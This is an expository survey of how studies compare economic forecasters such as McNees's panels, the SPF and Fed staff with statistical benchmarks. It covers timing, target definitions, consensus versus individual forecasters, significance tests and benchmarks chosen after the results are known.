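Whether a forecast beats a benchmark can depend on when it was made. McNees's tables for 1986 to 1991 include forecasts that Laurence Meyer's consulting firm issued early and late in each quarter. For current-quarter nominal GNP, the ratio of the firm's mean absolute error to that of Nelson's BMARK equations was 1.00 for the early forecasts and 0.67 for the late ones. For real GNP, the ratios were 1.00 and 0.74. Timing mattered less over four quarters, where the real GNP ratio fell only from 0.81 to 0.75.

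### Two versions of the same rule

Results also depend heavily on when the benchmark forecast is made, as McNees's *Wall Street Journal* panel shows. The 29 forecasters answered in the first days of January and July, a few weeks before the government published its first estimate for the quarter that had just ended. McNees compared their GNP forecasts with two same-change rules. One repeated growth from the last half-year for which the government had already published data. The other was made later, using the new estimate to repeat growth in the half-year that had just ended.

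Over the next half-year, 34% of the forecasters failed to beat the older rule and 93% failed to beat the newer one. The typical forecaster's MAE ratio was 0.86 against the older rule and 1.30 against the newer one. Over a full year, the ratios were 0.69 and 0.99.

Neither comparison is quite fair. The newer rule used a figure that nobody had when the forecasters answered. The older rule left out the last quarter, although forecasters had seen many monthly figures for it. A fair rule would include those monthly figures, and the typical forecaster's ratio against it would probably lie between the other two ratios.

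The same problem arises with financial prices, where a no-change rule can start from last month's average or from the price on the month's last day. *Forecasts of Period-average Exchange Rates* (2025), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, found that starting from the average was less accurate for almost all the countries it covered. Starting from the last day's price improved predictions of the direction of change by as much as 40%.

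If a price follows a daily random walk and a month has 21 trading days, forecasting the next month's average with the last day's price gives an RMSE 27% lower than forecasting it with the current month's average. A forecaster could therefore get an error ratio of 0.73 against the monthly-average benchmark just by repeating the last price.

### One quarter or the whole span

A year-ahead forecast can mean growth over the next four quarters or growth in the fourth quarter alone. The choice can change the answer because errors in separate quarters may cancel over the full year. The table shows the errors of two invented forecasters, in percentage points at annual rates.

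| | Outcome | Forecaster A | A's error | Forecaster B | B's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter 1 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Quarter 2 | 0.0 | 2.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| Quarter 3 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Quarter 4 | 1.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| MAE of the four quarters | | | 1.5 | | 1.0 |
| Error for the whole year | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Studies can rank forecasters differently depending on whether they measure accuracy by quarter or over the year. For example, one forecaster might predict the quarterly pattern perfectly but always be a point too low, while another misses the pattern by more than a point each quarter but gets the year exactly right. The first is more accurate by quarter, and the second is more accurate over the year.

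Real forecasts fall between these cases. In figures from Zarnowitz and Braun that Fildes and Stekler reproduce, the survey median's MAE for real GNP growth was 3.68 points at an annual rate for the fourth quarter alone, but 1.82 points for the four quarters together. Unlike McNees, Zarnowitz and Braun did not convert quarterly errors to annual rates, so their published figure for the single quarter is 0.92. A reader who compared their quarterly errors directly with McNees's would think the survey forecasters were four times as accurate as they were.

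The survey's RMSEs also show how much quarterly errors cancel over a year. For real GNP, the RMSEs for four successive quarters were 0.77%, 0.98%, 1.15% and 1.26%. If the errors were unrelated, the RMSE for the year would be the square root of the sum of the squared quarterly RMSEs, or 2.11%. It was actually 2.57%, so errors tended to repeat to some extent. Errors in the price deflator repeated much more, with an RMSE for the year of 2.06%, compared with the 1.28% that unrelated errors would have given. A forecaster who misjudges inflation in one quarter usually makes the same mistake in the next, so forecasting a year's inflation is harder than the errors for separate quarters might suggest.

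Studies disagree about the statistical benchmark BMARK partly because they scored different targets. Nelson and his successor Frederick Joutz scored its forecasts from the second quarter of 1976 to the end of 1985. The econometric services were more accurate at short horizons, but BMARK was among the best at three and four quarters ahead. In McNees's figures for 1986 to 1991, the services were more accurate for real GNP, and their lead grew with the horizon. Fildes and Stekler could only partly explain the disagreement. They noted that the studies covered different years, and that Nelson and Joutz scored individual quarters while McNees scored whole spans.

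McNees's earlier results help separate the two explanations. His sample for 1976 to 1989 includes all of Nelson and Joutz's years, and the services beat BMARK over every span. But he also reported that BMARK's forecasts of individual quarters were as accurate as the others. So the difference in target probably explains the conflict in those years.

A good start alone cannot explain the services' growing lead after 1985, because such a lead would shrink over longer spans, as it did in 1976–89. The services must have forecast the later quarters better or made errors that canceled each other more. Fildes and Stekler suggest that econometricians had improved how their models handle movements over time. However, the later sample has only 23 quarters, and McNees's rounding of the errors to one decimal place could shift the services' MAE ratios to BMARK by about 0.03.

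### The median or the individual

The typical forecaster's record can also differ from the panel's. In the *Wall Street Journal* panel, the ratio of a forecaster's mean absolute error to that of the older same-change rule ranged from 0.63 to 2.05 for GNP over the next half-year. A study of only one of these forecasters could therefore find errors well below the rule's or about twice as large.

A consensus forecast can beat a benchmark that most of its members lose to, because the members' unrelated errors cancel in the average. McNees averaged the scores of individual commercial services, while Stark and Clements scored a median forecast, which should favor the SPF somewhat.

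Differences between leading forecasters are usually too small to tell skill from luck. In McNees's tables for 1986 to 1991, the best forecaster's errors were on average less than 10% smaller than the runner-up's, and the best forecaster of a variable usually changed with the forecast horizon.

### What a significance test can tell

Macroeconomic samples contain fewer independent tests than quarters. McNees plotted one forecaster's errors in predicting four-quarter growth from 1971 to 1991. Nearly all the large errors came from the recessions of 1974–75 and 1981–82 and the recoveries after 1980 and 1982, and only two others exceeded 2.5 points. In 1979 and 1980, nearly every forecaster's one-quarter-ahead forecast had the wrong sign for six quarters in a row. A test that treated these misses as independent across quarters and forecasters would greatly overstate the evidence.

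Large errors are also more common than standard statistics assume. Harvey and Newbold (2000), in *Properties of Macroeconomic Forecast Errors*, examined SPF errors up to 1997 and found that the kurtosis of individual forecasters' inflation and GDP errors averaged about 6.5 or more. Kurtosis measures how often extreme values occur and equals 3 for a normal distribution. The uncertainty of an estimated MSFE grows with the square root of (kurtosis minus 1), so at a kurtosis of 6.5, 40 independent quarters give an estimate about as precise as 15 quarters of normally distributed errors. Absolute errors give extreme quarters less weight, which may be why Coroneo found significant differences more often with them than with squared errors.

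Harvey and Newbold also found that the consensus's errors for the quarter after the survey were correlated from one quarter to the next. Panelists make their next forecast before they know how wrong the last one was, so some correlation is inevitable. The original Diebold–Mariano test assumes that the correlation lasts one period fewer than the forecast horizon and estimates its strength from the sample. The assumed length can be too short, and a short sample gives a poor estimate of the strength.

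The choice of statistical test can change the answer. *ForeComp* (Shin and Schor, 2026) compares the SPF's forecasts of current-quarter output growth with a no-change rule over the 40 quarters from 2007 to 2016. The original test gave a statistic of 2.79, above the 5% significance cutoff of 1.96, so the SPF appeared to win. A newer version allows for correlation over more quarters and raises the cutoff to reflect the uncertainty in estimating that correlation. It gave a statistic of 2.26 against a cutoff of about 2.64, so the difference was no longer significant. Over the 120 quarters from 1987 to 2016, the newer tests did confirm the SPF's lead in the current quarter.

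Some studies may differ because of the statistical test they used to compare forecasts. In simulations with two equally accurate forecasts over 75 periods, the original test wrongly found a significant difference in accuracy 16% of the time at the longest horizon, 12 periods ahead, instead of the intended 5%. The newer version did so about 5% of the time. Some older findings that forecasters significantly beat a benchmark may therefore be false positives, especially at long horizons.

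Tests can also miss real differences in accuracy. A naive rule often makes errors in the same direction for many periods, so the difference between its errors and a forecaster's is strongly correlated over time. According to *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (2024), this correlation makes the Diebold–Mariano test less able to detect that the rule is worse. In the paper's example, the test did not detect that an AR(1) was more accurate than naive benchmarks at short horizons. Failing to reject equal accuracy against a naive rule is therefore weak evidence that the two forecasts are equally good.

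### Benchmarks picked after the race

Researchers who try many models and report the best one give the benchmark an unfair advantage, because nobody using the models at the time knew which would do best. Suppose 27 methods are equally good, but luck shifts each one's measured RMSE independently, with a standard deviation of 5%. The best will look about 10% better than the average. Real methods make similar errors, so this advantage is usually smaller, but it can still exceed the margin between forecasters and a good model.

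Clark and McCracken compared the SPF with the most accurate of their time-series forecasts in each period. The SPF's RMSE ratio for current-quarter growth was 0.69 in 1970–84 and 0.86 in 1985–2005, while for growth over the following four quarters it was 1.04 and 1.05. They warn that this comparison is unrealistically hard on the survey, because nobody could have known in advance which method would win. One of their VARs went from an average rank of about 18 among 86 methods in 1970–84 to 64 in 1985–2005. When they used tests that correct for searching across many methods, none of the alternatives beat a simple one-variable model in their 1996–2005 sample.

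### The main studies side by side

When the last column has two ratios, the first is for the current quarter and the second is for about a year ahead. They are RMSE ratios unless otherwise noted in the table.

| Study | Forecaster | Benchmark | Years | Target | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McNees, 1990 | Four services | BMARK | 1976–89 | Real GNP, spans | Revised outcomes | 0.78, 0.88 |
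| McNees, 1990 | Four services | Litterman's BVAR | 1980–89 | Real GNP, spans | Revised outcomes | 0.90, 1.07 |
| McNees, 1992 | Typical member of a panel of 29 | Two same-change rules | 1986–91 | Real GNP, next half-year | First-release outcomes | MAE ratio 0.86 or 1.30 |
| Lupoletti and Webb | Three services | VAR | 1970–83 | Real GNP | Revised data for the VAR | Services ahead at all horizons |
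| Artis and Zhang | IMF | BVAR | 1980–87 | Growth and inflation in seven countries | Revised data for the BVAR | BVAR ahead in 8 of 28 comparisons, or 13 with an extra quarter of data |
| Zarnowitz and Braun | Survey panel | ARIMA and VARs | 1968–90 | Several variables | Early outcomes, revised data for the VARs | Panel usually ahead |
| Clements, 2010 | SPF median | AR | 1981–2007 | Real GDP, single quarters | Outcomes two quarters later | 0.82, 0.96 |
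| Stark | SPF median | AR | 1985–2007 | Output, single quarters | First-release outcomes | 0.81, 0.98 |
| Stark | SPF median | AR | 1985–2007 | Output, single quarters | 2010 outcomes | 0.91, 1.02 |
| Campbell | SPF median | AR(1) | 1984–2003 | Output, one quarter and one year | Revised data for the AR(1) | 1.04, 1.11 |
| D'Agostino and colleagues | SPF median | Ten-year average growth | 1985–99 | Output, spans | Real-time data for the benchmark | 0.88, 0.86 |
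| Faust and Wright, 2009 | Fed staff | AR | 1980–2000 | Output, single quarters | The staff's own data files for the AR | 0.78, 0.96 |
| Clark and McCracken | SPF | Best of many time-series methods | 1985–2005 | Output, one quarter and one year | First-release outcomes | 0.86, 1.05 |
| Ang and colleagues | SPF median | ARMA(1,1) | 1985–2002 | Consumer prices, next year | Hardly revised | 0.78 |
| Goulet Coulombe | SPF median | AR | 2007–19 | Real GDP | Revised data | 0.90, 0.93 |
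| Montes-Galdón | SPF median | AR with 12 monthly lags | 2021–23 | Inflation, next 12 months | 2026 outcomes | 1.44 |

A test that avoided these problems would meet several conditions:

- The researcher chooses the benchmark before seeing the results, and estimates it only on figures published by the forecaster's deadline, including monthly ones.
- The same outcome data apply to both sides, with a second version as a check.
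- Single quarters and whole spans have separate scores, as do the consensus and its members.
- The sample includes several recessions, and the results also appear without the most extreme quarters.
- The significance tests suit short samples and allow for any search among models.

Stark's study comes closest to a fair comparison. He used the data available when the forecasts were made, compared the panel's forecasts with five versions of the outcome, and gave some benchmarks monthly data, though not the output benchmark. However, he used an older type of significance test, and the 23 years he studied include only two recessions, those of 1990–91 and 2001, both mild.
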